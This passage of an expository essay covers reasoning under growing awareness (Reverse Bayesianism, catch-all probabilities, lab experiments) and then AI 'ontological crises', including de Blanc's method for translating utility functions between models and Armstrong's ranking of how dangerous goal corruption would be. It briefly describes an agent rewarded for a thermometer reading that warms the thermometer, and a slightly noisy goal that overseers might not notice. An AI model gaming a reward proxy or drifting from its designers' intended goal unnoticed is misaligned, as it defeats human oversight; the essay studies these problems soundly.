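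*Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2024) proposes a simpler repair that keeps a single set of states. In a state where the agent is unaware, she considers no state possible, and Rathke adjusts the definition of knowledge so that she does not thereby know everything. This avoids the contradiction in the short proof. But the agent then knows nothing in that state and is unaware of every event, a kind of all-or-nothing unawareness that Dekel and colleagues had already shown to be possible but uninteresting. The model therefore does not fit the physician of 1775, who lacked one concept but knew a good deal of medicine.

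Unawareness would be of little interest to decision theory if it never made a difference to choices. Schipper (2009), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, applies the lattice to decisions and shows how an observer could tell it apart from a probability of zero. A buyer of a firm can choose among three contracts that differ only in how they treat a possible lawsuit:

| Contract | Who bears the cost of a lawsuit | Extra payment to the seller |
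|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | None |
| 2 | Seller | None |
| 3 | Seller | Due if there is no lawsuit |

A buyer who is sure there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2, but she prefers contract 2 to contract 3, which would cost her the extra payment. A buyer who is sure there will be a lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3, but not between 1 and 2. Only a buyer who has missed the clauses about the lawsuit is indifferent among all three, because nobody can give a probability of zero both to an event and to its negation. Only an observer who already has the concept of the lawsuit can apply this test, so the buyer could not use it to discover her own unawareness.

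### Reverse Bayesianism

The standard rule for learning is conditionalisation. When an agent learns A, her new probability for B should be her old probability for B given A. The rule applies only if she already had a probability for A, so it does not help a physician who hears of oxygen for the first time.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, which they called Reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, restate it as a general principle. If A and B are two simple possibilities that exclude each other, and the agent gave both a positive probability before her awareness grew, then

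$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)}$$

where P is her probability before the growth and P⁺ her probability after it. Ordinary learning removes possibilities from her list, and this rule is for the reverse case, in which her list gets longer.

Their example is a person who wonders what a cinema will show tonight. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.5 to a thriller, 0.3 to a comedy and 0.2 to a musical. It then occurs to her that the film might be a drama, and she gives that 0.2. She must divide the remaining 0.8 among the three old genres in their old proportions, so they get 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. A thriller is still five thirds as likely as a comedy. The rule does not determine the probability of a drama. If she had given it 0.5, the others would have fallen to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1.

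Adding a drama to the list is an expansion. In a refinement, an old possibility splits into several. If the film-goer realises that a thriller may use easy or difficult language, she might divide its probability of 0.5 into 0.3 for easy and 0.2 for difficult, and leave the probabilities of the comedy and the musical unchanged. The jade buyer also made a refinement when she divided jade into nephrite and jadeite.

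The philosopher Richard Bradley supports the rule for both kinds of growth. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) quotes a passage in which he argues that finding one's categories too coarse gives no reason to change one's attitude to the coarse categories. That is plausible for probabilities, but not for values. The jade buyer stayed as confident as before that the stone was jade, yet jade became worth less to her. She could not have used reverse Bayesianism to work out what each mineral was worth.

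### Counterexamples

Steele and Stefánsson agree that the rule is compelling in the cases its supporters designed it for, but deny that rationality always requires it. In one of their counterexamples, the film-goer is wondering whether the film is a thriller or a comedy, and whether it is in French or German, when she realises that the difficulty of the language will affect her enjoyment. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language. She also associates easy language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller.

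Suppose, for illustration, that she began with a probability of 0.5 for each genre. She now thinks easy language is 80% likely, and that thrillers make up 70% of films in easy language and 30% of films in difficult language. Her probability for a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The ratio of thriller to comedy has risen from 1 to about 1.6. This breaks the rule, though she seems to have reasoned well.

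A defender of the rule could say that the film-goer first became aware of language difficulty, which should have left the ratio at 1, and then separately took account of the owner's character. But she already knew about the owner, and she could not have seen how his character mattered until she had the concept of difficulty. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that growing awareness blurs the boundary between old and new commitments. In their view, the agent replaces her whole set of possibilities, and she may understand each old proposition differently because it now stands in relation to new ones.

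They therefore restrict the rule to pairs of possibilities for which the growth is "evidentially irrelevant". Let N be the claim that at least one of the new possibilities is true. The ratio of A to B should stay fixed if A and B are both incompatible with N, or if their ratio given N equals their old ratio. In the film case, N is the claim that the language is either easy or difficult, which is certain to be true. The restricted rule then requires only that the ratio stay fixed if it stays fixed. The film-goer no longer breaks the rule, but only because it no longer constrains her beliefs.

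Mahtani presents two cases that create a harder problem. In the first, someone is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. She hears singing in the shower and assigns a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to the singer being Bob. As far as she knows, Bob is the only tenant, so "the singer is a tenant" also gets 0.5. Then she realizes there may be another tenant. If "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" must keep their ratio of 1, the probability that another tenant is singing must be zero. Requiring the ratio to hold only between possibilities that exclude each other does not help. "The landlord" and "a tenant" would have to stay at 0.5 each, and Bob's probability would have to equal the landlord's, which again leaves zero for another tenant.

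Steele and Stefánsson's restriction gives a better answer here. It fixes only the ratio between the probability that the landlord is the singer and the probability that Bob is, because both possibilities are incompatible with the other tenant being the singer. The guest could assign a probability of one third to each of the three people, which would raise the probability that the singer is a tenant to two thirds.

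The other case concerns a fair ten pence coin. Someone assigns probability 0.5 each to heads and tails, and believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so "lion" also gets 0.5. She then becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The logical structure is the same as in the flat case, with heads in place of the landlord, the lion in place of Bob and Stonehenge in place of the other tenant. But if heads and the lion have to stay equal, any probability for Stonehenge will pull heads below 0.5. Giving Stonehenge 0.1, for example, would leave heads with 0.45. Because the coin is fair, she should keep heads at 0.5 and take Stonehenge's share from the lion alone.

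Mahtani argues that no restriction of the rule will work, because the two cases have the same form but need different answers. In her view, a theory has to take into account the agent's dispositions, including attitudes to propositions the agent has not yet thought of. Someone who believes that the coin is fair is already disposed to say that tails has a probability of one half, whatever picture is on that side, but the guest in the flat has no such disposition about tenants.

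In both cases some of the old ratios survive, and the agent can tell which from her reasons for her old probabilities. She gave tails 0.5 because the coin was symmetric, and gave the lion 0.5 only because she took it to be the same outcome as tails. In the flat, the guest divided her confidence between two people, and gave "a tenant" 0.5 only because she took it to mean Bob. An agent can keep a ratio if her reasons for it did not depend on her list of possibilities being complete. This is useful advice but not a formal rule, because an agent's probabilities do not include the reasons behind them.

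### Catch-alls

An agent could try to avoid these problems by reserving some probability in advance. Suppose the film-goer had started with 0.4 for a thriller, 0.24 for a comedy, 0.16 for a musical and 0.2 for a catch-all, "some other genre". When she thinks of dramas, she can divide the 0.2 into 0.15 for a drama and 0.05 for genres she still hasn't thought of. Her other probabilities don't need to change, so the apparent expansion is now a refinement of the catch-all.

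Karni and Vierø added a catch-all outcome to their theory in 2017. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a student choosing between two doctoral programmes. She expects to work at either a research university or a teaching college. A state specifies where each programme would lead, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 states. Adding "some other kind of job" as a catch-all gives 3 × 3 = 9. When she realises that she might work in the private sector, she has three outcomes she can describe plus the catch-all, which gives 4 × 4 = 16. The theory allows her probability for the catch-all to rise or fall after such a discovery. It could fall because there is one fewer possibility left to find, or rise because she has learned that her list was incomplete.

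Critics object that nobody can reason properly with a catch-all. The student cannot say how much she would like a job she has not thought of, or how likely a good grade would be if she were heading for such a job. Without these numbers, she cannot calculate an expected utility or update on evidence in the usual way. Many philosophers have concluded that Bayesian theory needs to be amended to handle cases where people become aware of new possibilities.

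Chloé de Canson rejects this conclusion in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024). She argues that all growth in awareness is refinement, and that orthodox Bayesian theory can accommodate it without modification. Her view is supported by the Bayesian assumption that an agent who has a probability for a proposition also has one for its negation, and likewise for combinations of propositions. A film-goer who can think "thriller" and "comedy" can therefore also think "neither", which includes drama.

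The refinement view works for a film-goer who already suspected that her list was incomplete, but has difficulty with one who took it to be complete. In Steele and Stefánsson's model, "neither" was a contradiction for the second film-goer before dramas occurred to her, and had a probability of zero. If so, refinement alone cannot give a drama any probability, because the parts of something with probability zero must also have probability zero. She would first have to raise the probability of "neither" above zero, which conditionalisation never does.

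A catch-all also helps when the existing categories are mistaken. A chemist in 1770 who gave 10% to "burning works in some way that nobody has described" would have had a place for the oxygen theory when it arrived. Preserving ratios does not protect against a list that rests on a false theory, since his other states, which all involved phlogiston, could have kept their ratios to one another although none was true.

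In *How Should Your Beliefs Change When Your Awareness Grows?* (2022), Richard Pettigrew asks which rules the standard arguments for conditionalisation would support when applied to new awareness instead of new evidence. The arguments all support the same rule for new evidence, but they support several different rules for new awareness, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. He concludes that rationality constrains people's response to new awareness much less than their response to new evidence. Probabilities must still add up properly both before and after the change, but much of the connection between the two sets of probabilities is left to the agent's judgement.

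### Laboratory tests

Becker and co-authors ran two experiments to test whether people follow Reverse Bayesianism. In the first, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn. It held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, but the participants did not know these numbers. They estimated the probability of each prize, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then revealed a hidden second urn, showed the participants a ball from it with a new prize, and emptied its 15 balls into the first urn. The new prize was 15 tokens for some participants and 375 for others. Everyone then estimated the probabilities again.

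The true probabilities fell from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48, with 0.2 for the new prize. Depending on the group, participants lowered their estimates by an average of 0.08 to 0.10 for the 80-token prize, where the correct reduction was 0.08, and by 0.11 to 0.14 for the 190-token prize, where it was 0.12. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the work, reports that the average ratio between the two old prizes changed by less than 0.04 in every group. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured an unchanged ratio by between 7 to 1 and 16 to 1.

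Individual results varied a lot around the averages. Only 68 of the 343 participants with usable ratios kept them exactly the same. In one of the four groups, the ratio moved in one direction for 61 people and in the other for 29. That imbalance was statistically significant, although most of the changes were small. So people followed the rule approximately and on average, which is still notable because people often break the ordinary Bayesian rules in experiments.

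In the second experiment, 174 students at Warwick Business School each made 30 draws from each of four virtual urns, which held 100 marbles in two, three or four colours. After every draw they estimated the probability of each colour they had seen and of "any other" colour. When a new colour appeared, the ratios between their estimates for the old colours again showed no significant change once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests. The evidence was weaker than in the first experiment, with some Bayes factors below 2, and many participants had left their old estimates unchanged.

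When a new colour appeared, the Warwick participants' estimates for that colour and for any further colours added up to more than they had previously given to the catch-all "any other". On the refinement view, the parts should add up to the original whole. Becker and colleagues treat the excess as a known bias, in which people give more probability to a possibility when someone spells out its parts. Some increase was reasonable, however, because the participants had just seen a marble of an unlisted colour, which is evidence that unlisted colours are common.

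Neither experiment gave anyone a new concept. The participants already understood what a ball worth 15 tokens or a green marble was, but had not expected one. In the urn with prizes, the experimenters added new balls and left the old ones alone, so keeping the ratio was the right answer. The results show that people can follow the rule where it is correct, but not what they would do with Mahtani's coin, where following it would be a mistake.

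*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the research, partly fills this gap. It again found no systematic departure from Reverse Bayesianism when the new world contained elements of the old one. When a change of regime was possible, however, people eventually gave up their model of the old world and adopted a completely different one. That is closer to what chemists did with phlogiston, and it suggests that people preserve ratios by default, but stop doing so when they doubt the old model itself.

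### Planning for growth

People can often predict that they will become aware of something new, but not what it will be. Steele and Stefánsson discuss the example of solar radiation management, a technique that could reduce global warming. Even its supporters admit that present science cannot predict its worldwide effects, and the history of technology suggests that some of them will be ones nobody has thought of yet. In their book, Steele and Stefánsson argue that an agent can plan for growth in awareness with only a modest extension of standard theory. They defend a principle called Awareness Reflection, on which an agent's present probabilities should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have after her awareness grows. They support it with a Dutch book argument, which aims to show that anyone who violates the principle will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

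The jade buyer can use the same idea for values. At the start she valued the uncertain stone at 7, and the price was 6. Suppose she expects a gemmologist to tell her something about jade next week. She has no idea what it will be, but she thinks she is equally likely to value the stone at 10 or at 4 afterwards. The average is still 7, so her present valuation is consistent with her forecast. If she buys now, she expects to gain 1. If she waits, she will buy only if the value turns out to be 10, so she expects to gain 0.5 × 4 = 2. Waiting is better as long as it reduces her expected gain by less than 1, for instance through the risk that someone else buys the stone. She can work this out without any description of what she will learn.

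If she instead expected her later valuations to average 5, then under the reflection principle she should lower her present valuation of the stone to 5 without waiting to find out why. She should therefore decline it at a price of 6.

The calculation depends on a forecast, and the obvious source for one is past surprises of the same kind. An official considering whether to release an animal to control a pest in Australia could count how often earlier releases had effects that their planners never imagined. The moth that Australians released against prickly pear in the 1920s did destroy the cactus, but other releases there ended badly. Someone assessing a technology without close precedents, or an altruist trying to affect the very distant future, has much less to count. The agent also has to trust her future self. If she expected the gemmologist to confuse her, she would have no reason to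 adopt her later opinions in advance.

There is some evidence that people find it hard to reserve probability for surprises. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues warned 193 participants that new kinds of ball might be added to the urn, but 182 of them still gave probabilities for the two known prizes that added up to exactly 1, leaving nothing for a new one. Yet when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell a draw from the urn, the warned groups asked for 135 to 138 tokens on average, compared with 110 in the unwarned groups. Becker and colleagues suggest that hope outweighed fear, but note that this way of asking tends to produce higher prices for more uncertain gambles. If their suggestion is right, the possibility of a new prize affected what people thought the urn was worth, even though their stated probabilities left no room for it.

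All these methods assume that the agent can still value outcomes after her awareness has grown. Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic ends as given and leave the analysis of those ends to others. The jade buyer could forecast a value of 10 or 4 only because she expected that, after hearing the gemmologist, she would know what she wanted from a stone.

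## 2011 to 2013: translating a goal from an old model to a new one

The jade buyer could ask herself what she had wanted from a stone, but a machine whose goal mentions jade can't do this unless its designers give it a method. Peter de Blanc proposed one in 2011, while at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His method matches the states of the new model to those of the old one as closely as it can, then transfers the old utilities to the new states. He tried it on examples small enough to check by hand, which makes it easy to see where it works and where it fails.

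### Why a better model causes a crisis

De Blanc assumes that programmers write an agent's utility function by assigning a number to each state in its model. They can do this only for a model they understand, such as one they built themselves. An agent confined to that model could never model the world better than its programmers do, so they have good reason to let it adopt a better model. But its utility function is still defined only for the old model's states. When the agent uses the new model to predict an action's outcome, the resulting state has no assigned utility, so the agent can't compare its options.

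In his example, an agent trained in classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Classical physics explains temperature by the movement of atoms, so the programmers can define this goal in terms of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, the basic objects in that model may not include clearly defined atoms, in which case the agent can no longer use its goal to decide which quantum states to prefer.

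Such an agent needs a translation even before it decides which physical theory is correct. While it gives some probability to each of two theories, it needs a utility function for both, like the jade buyer weighing two accounts of jade.

Designers could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensory input, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, does this by maximising the rewards that arrive on one of its input channels. De Blanc rejects this solution because the designers want certain changes in the world, and the reward signal is only a stand-in for them. An agent rewarded for a thermometer reading of 20 degrees could warm the thermometer and leave the room cold. He wants the utility function to be about the room, even though a change of model can then disrupt it.

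### The corridor

De Blanc uses models with a finite number of states. Each action has a transition matrix T, a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. An output matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

In his corridor example, the agent believes that it lives in a corridor of four cells and then learns that there are five. It can move left or right, and a move into the wall leaves it where it is. In the old model, a move to the right has these results:

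| Cell the agent starts from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell it ends up in | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

In the transition matrix for this action, each column stands for a starting cell and each row for a cell the agent could end up in. The first column, for example, has a 1 in its second row and a 0 in the others, because moving right from the first cell always leads to the second. The new model has a similar matrix with five rows and columns. For A, suppose the sensor reports "left wall" in the first cell, "right wall" in the last and "open" in between.

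If the new model were the old one with its cells renamed, the agent could pair the states one to one, in a perfect match called an isomorphism, and keep its utilities. Four cells cannot be paired one to one with five, so de Blanc looks for the closest thing to an isomorphism, using probabilistic maps. A map φ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states, so a new cell can count as partly one old cell and partly another. A second map, written ψ here, takes each old state to a distribution over new states.

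Once the agent has φ, it gives each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{o} \varphi(o \mid s)\,U_0(o)$$

Here s is a state in the new model, o is a state in the old one, and φ(o | s) is the share of s that counts as o. The new utility function is the old one composed with φ, or U₀ ∘ φ.

### Choosing the two maps

The agent chooses φ and ψ together so that each model, seen through the maps, behaves as much like the other as possible. De Blanc measures the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence. If D applied to two matrices means the sum of the divergences between their matching columns, the quantity to minimise can be written as

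$$\sum_{x}\Big[D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \psi\big) + D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \varphi\big)\Big] + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi\big)$$

where x runs over the actions, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. Each term makes a different demand:

- **D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ)**: if the agent translates an old state into the new model, acts there and translates the result back, it should end up where the old model says it would.
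- **D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ)**: the same should hold for a new state that makes the round trip through the old model.
- **D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)**: an old state should give the same sensor readings as the new states it maps to.
- **D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ)**: a new state should give the same readings as the old states it maps to.

If the models are isomorphic, the agent can bring the whole sum down to zero. Otherwise it has to compromise. Suppose, for example, that φ maps the middle cell of the new corridor entirely to the old second cell, and that ψ maps the old end cells to the new end cells. A left move from the middle cell should lead to the new second cell. In the old model, however, the same move leads from the second cell to the first, which ψ maps to the new first cell. The new second cell therefore gets a probability of zero, and the divergence is infinite. If φ maps the middle cell entirely to the old third cell,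 right moves fail in the same way. The middle cell therefore has to map to a mixture of the two old cells, and because the corridor is symmetric, the best mixture is half and half.

De Blanc's published φ comes very close to this:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.504 | 0 | 0 |
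| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two new cells match the first two old cells, the last two match the last two, and the middle cell is split.

Even a good compromise can leave a large mismatch. With an even split, the best ψ sends the old second cell to the new second cell with probability 0.71 and to the middle cell with probability 0.29, and it mirrors this for the old third cell. A right move from the middle cell then comes out correctly only about 36% of the time, which adds about 1.5 bits to the sum. The sum over all moves and cells is about 9.8 bits.

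In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader asked why de Blanc had used Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose value depends on the order of the two distributions, and wondered whether it would make an agent change its ontology erratically. The formula adds divergences that use each model in turn as the standard of comparison, so swapping the models along with the maps doesn't change the sum. The reader's worry does have some basis when the model changes repeatedly. If the agent translated the goal "be in the third cell" into the new model and back again, the old third cell would be worth about 0.85 instead of 1, and the old second cell about 0.14 instead of 0. An agent that expects several changes of model should therefore keep its original utility function and translate from that each time.

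### Two goals in a longer corridor

The same φ has very different effects on two simple goals, each of which assigns a utility of 1 to one old cell and 0 to the others.

| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be at the right end" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Be in the third cell" | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of reaching the right end carries over to the new model unchanged. In both models, the last cell is the only one where moving right changes nothing, so the agent can recognise the right end however many cells come before it.

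The other translation is harder to judge. The agent now prefers the fourth cell to the third, although its goal was to be in the third. Whether this is a mistake depends on why the designers chose that cell. They may have wanted the agent two steps from the left wall, which now means the third cell, or one step from the right wall, which means the fourth. Or they may have wanted it on a particular stretch of floor. If the corridor is still the same length and the cells are equal in size, the old third cell ran from 50% to 75% of the way along. Half of the new third cell and three quarters of the new fourth lie within that stretch, so their values should be 0.5 and 0.75. In the four-cell corridor, all three goals referred to the same cell, so the designers had no reason to say which they meant.

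Newton's "mass" had the same kind of ambiguity. The rule based on Field's account would leave the choice between the third and fourth cells open, because the readings give different answers. De Blanc's method does pick one, because its formula compares the effects of single moves, which gives extra weight to a cell's distance from the nearer wall. For the old third cell, that was the right-hand wall. The goal does not specify that this is the distance that matters.

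The figure of 0.496 is also odd. An agent that can move freely will go to the fourth cell, so the figure matters only in trade-offs. In the third cell, for instance, the agent would accept a loss of up to 0.504 to move to the fourth. It acts as though there were a 49.6% chance that the new third cell is "really" the old third cell. But it already knows the whole layout of the corridor, so it has no fact left to discover that would settle whether it is.

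The method does not use the utility function to choose φ. It matches the models on what actions do and what sensors report, so it protects a goal only if the goal depends on a difference in one of these. Designers would therefore do well to give the agent sensors for the things its goal is about. Suppose they cared about the old model's third cell because it contained a charger, and the charger turned out to be in the third of the new model's five cells. If the agent had a sensor for electrical power, treating the new fourth cell as entirely the old third cell would predict power where there is none, and the divergence would be infinite.

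*Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers on AI typically illustrate the problem with examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve it. The right end of the corridor is one such example. The third cell is a better test because two sensible designers could disagree about how to resolve it.

### Colthurst's staircase

In 2013 Thomas Colthurst made two objections to de Blanc's method. The smaller one was that an agent should not have to construct φ, because the evidence that convinces a scientist to adopt a new theory usually also shows how the theory relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, limited relative velocities to the speed of light and provided the rule for combining them. This objection seems right for theories that people have worked out and can explain. It is less helpful for a model that a machine has learned from data, which may predict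 well without any account of how it relates to the model it replaces.

Colthurst's larger objection was that composing U with φ gives the agent a utility function it probably doesn't want. Suppose an agent believes that the world is a line with positions 0 to 9, and its utility is its position. It then learns that there are really 100 positions, from 0 to 99. If φ maps each new position to an old one by dropping the last digit, positions 30 to 39 all have a utility of 3, and the utility jumps to 4 at position 40, so a graph of the new function looks like a staircase. An agent at position 31 with enough fuel for five steps would gain nothing by moving, although it is supposed to want to get as far along the line as possible. Colthurst compares this to aliasing, the jagged edges that appear when a computer draws a smooth line with too few pixels. He would prefer a smooth function, such as the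 position divided by ten.

His remedy is to start with a prior over utility functions, a probability distribution that favours some kinds of utility function over others. The agent then picks the most favoured function for which the average utility of the new states belonging to each old state equals that old state's utility. His own smooth example doesn't quite meet this condition, because the positions from 30 to 39, divided by ten, average 3.45 instead of 3. Subtracting 0.45 from every utility fixes this without affecting any choice.

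Colthurst calls the considerations behind the prior "meta-preferences" and suggests three. Smooth utility functions are better than jagged ones, so states that an action can easily turn into one another should have similar utilities. Functions should respect any symmetry in how actions affect the world. And functions that a short, fast program can compute are better than complicated ones. He does not think mathematics alone can supply the right prior. Suppose designers make an agent cautious about gambling with one resource, and it later discovers a second. Only its meta-preferences, or evidence that the two resources are interchangeable, will make it cautious about the second. He leaves it to the designers to choose good meta-preferences.

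A reply to Colthurst points out that φ is probabilistic. Since the new utility is an average over old states, it can change gradually if the probabilities do. In the corridor, for example, if the agent values the four old cells at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the published φ gives the five new cells values of 1, 2, 2.496, 3 and 4. These values rise at every step, but unevenly.

The reply shows that the staircase is avoidable, but not that the method will always avoid it. When a new model simply divides an old state into several, φ can send each of them to the old state with certainty. In the jade buyer's case, nephrite and jadeite both count as jade, so composition gives both jade's old value of 10. She therefore still buys the stone, though on reflection she valued the minerals at 4 and 16. No choice of φ could have produced the 16, because each new value is an average of old values, and the highest old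 value was 10. An agent using this method can therefore never discover that something in its new model is better than everything in its old one.

Colthurst's remedy allows values of 4 and 16, because their plain average is 10. But it also allows 10 and 10, and a prior for smoothness, symmetry and simplicity would favour that answer. To reach 4 and 16, the agent would need to know what the buyer likes about stones. The averaging condition also wrongly assumes that her old value was a sound average. Smoothness can mislead an agent too. If the goal is to stay out of one dangerous cell, giving neighbouring cells some of that cell's disvalue would keep the agent away from safe cells.

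### When no good match exists

Jade splits into two real minerals, but phlogiston corresponds to nothing in modern chemistry. De Blanc's method gives a translation even for a category like phlogiston, because the probabilities in each column of φ must add up to 1. Every new state therefore counts as some mixture of old ones, however little it resembles them. A large total divergence is a sign of a bad match, but the formula has no threshold above which the agent should conclude that its goal has lost its meaning.

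*Model-based Utility Functions*, also from 2011, proposes a different method, in which designers write specifications for kinds of objects they know the environment contains. The agent learns a model from its observations and actions, then searches the model for structures that fit the specifications. If it finds none, it either fails or keeps exploring. This seems the better response for a goal about phlogiston, since the agent would at least not act on a meaningless translation. However, the designers have to write specifications that will identify the right objects in a model they haven't seen yet.

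In October 2011, Stuart Armstrong published an informal typology of what might happen if translation failed in a powerful AI. LessWrong lists it under *ontological crisis*. It starts with an agent that wants to maximise pleasure over time and then learns that time is relative. Armstrong suggests that the agent might accelerate happy people to near the speed of light, or forbid them to move. Either could follow from relativity. At 60% of light speed, a traveller lives through four years while five pass on Earth. An agent that measures pleasure by Earth's clocks could stretch a happy life of 80 years to 100 by putting the person on a ship at that speed. An agent that counts the years people live through in the coming century would count only 80 for the traveller, so it would keep everyone at home.

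Armstrong ranked five results of a crisis by how dangerous they would be:

| Result of the crisis | Danger |
|---|---|
| The AI can no longer understand the world | None |
| Its utility function is scrambled, and it cannot affect the result | Low |
| Its utility function is scrambled, but it can affect the result | Very high |
| Its utility function is the old one with a lot of noise | Maximal |
| Its utility function is the old one with a little noise | High |

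He ranked heavy noise above complete scrambling because people might notice a bizarre new goal but miss one that resembled the old goal. In the corridor, to take a harmless example, an observer who saw the agent stop one cell from the right wall, as it always had, might not realise that it was no longer in the third cell.

Other forum users doubted that the first two results were safe. An agent that could hardly affect its utility might still gather resources, on the small chance that they would help. One commenter thought that if the overall goal stopped guiding the system, a part such as the memory manager could end up directing its behaviour. Armstrong replied that he had meant values that were impossible to influence, not just difficult to influence. The ranking consists of informed guesses, and neither he nor his critics had a working system to test it on.

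### Agents that never give up their ontology

Another commenter on the typology questioned whether a crisis would happen at all. If designers state an agent's prior and its utility function in the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology, because evidence only moves probability among the hypotheses it started with. When the world doesn't fit that ontology, the agent will either become more and more confused or, if its hypotheses are rich enough, explain the strange observations using its old concepts. Its utility function will still apply, but it may no longer correspond to reality as the designers intended.

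In the corridor, for example, suppose every hypothesis the agent can consider has four cells, but some allow its wheels to slip, so that a move occasionally fails. Getting from the left wall to the right wall of the real corridor takes four moves, but three should be enough if there are four cells. The agent concludes that its wheels slip once on every crossing. The first move can't have failed, because the sensor reports "open" after it instead of "left wall". The slip must have happened by the end of the third move, because otherwise the sensor would report "right wall" at that point. So either the second or the third move failed. If the agent has no reason to favour one over the other, after two moves it gives a probability of one half to being in the second cell and one half to being in the third.

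These are almost exactly the probabilities that de Blanc's φ gives to the middle cell. The agent's expected utilities for the five real cells also match those from the translated goal. This agent has had no ontological crisis and has not replaced its model, but the difficulty over the third cell remains as ordinary doubt about the agent's location. The agent also holds a false belief about its wheels, so it might pay to have them repaired.

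The commenter was therefore right that crises in de Blanc's sense happen only to agents that switch models. But an agent that cannot switch may be worse for its designers, because its confident explanation that its wheels are slipping gives them no sign that its concepts no longer fit the world.

The same commenter thought it unlikely that people would build AI by writing down a prior and a utility function in one ontology. The commenter considered it more important how well an AI extends its values to new situations of every kind, and expected that an AI that did this well before an ontological crisis would very probably keep doing it well during one. This is plausible for crises that resemble the earlier situations. The corridor example gives a reason for caution, because all three readings of "third cell" would have agreed in every four-cell corridor the agent could have practised on.

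### Limits of the method

De Blanc presented his procedure as one possible approach, and argued mainly that agents need some well-defined way to resolve a crisis. He restricted the method to models with a finite number of states and demonstrated it only on small ones. The restriction matters because the number of states doubles with each yes-or-no fact a model records. A model that records 30 such facts has about a billion states, and a φ between two models of that size has about a billion billion entries. The method also treats each state as a single item with no parts, so a goal about one object in a room has to be restated for every possible arrangement of the others.

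One reader on LessWrong agreed that the problem was important but thought that a search for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing and upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical questions. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) is milder, calling the paper a preliminary attempt. It takes the central idea to be that small changes in an ontology should lead to utility functions that nearly match. Much depends on what counts as small, since adding just the third cell was enough to send the agent somewhere else.

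The problem was still open at the end of the decade. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they model, describes ontological crises as an especially interesting case of a more general problem. The general problem is that an agent needs models at several levels, some about tables and chairs and others about finer detail, and these models do not match perfectly. Researchers later proved theorems about when two models must share a concept, which bears on whether a good φ exists.

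De Blanc pointed out that people go through ontological crises too. He suggested studying how they reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, since designers who want machines to serve human values may need to know this.

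## 2012 to 2016: human values after a change of world-view

In 2012 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that people face the same problem as de Blanc's agents and have so far mostly avoided it. He begins with a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, school physics and simple psychology for the people and pets. A prankster then replaces the model with modern particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as its input. When it is given particles instead, it returns an error and the robot crashes.

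Dai thinks human desires are also based on an everyday picture of the world, whose basic items are the self, other people and "dumb matter". In this picture, pain works like a label attached to a person, and selfishness is easy because one object is labelled "self" and gets special treatment. Physics has no such labels, so an AI that modelled the world as particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

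To confront this fully, people would have to adopt physics as their model of the world and restate their desires in its terms. Dai thought nobody knew how to do that. Instead, people keep their old model and desires, and add rules of thumb that use physics for particular purposes. For example, a doctor can use a drug that blocks nerve signals without deciding which arrangements of particles count as pain.

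Dai thought this was rather clever, but doubted that it would work in a future where people could copy or merge their minds. One commenter on his essay asked what would happen to equal voting. Suppose a town of 100 people splits 60 to 40, and someone in the minority makes 25 copies of herself. If the copies can vote, her side now wins 65 to 60. The principle that everyone counts equally doesn't settle whether they can, because the people who adopted it never had to consider copies.

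### Must it add up to normality?

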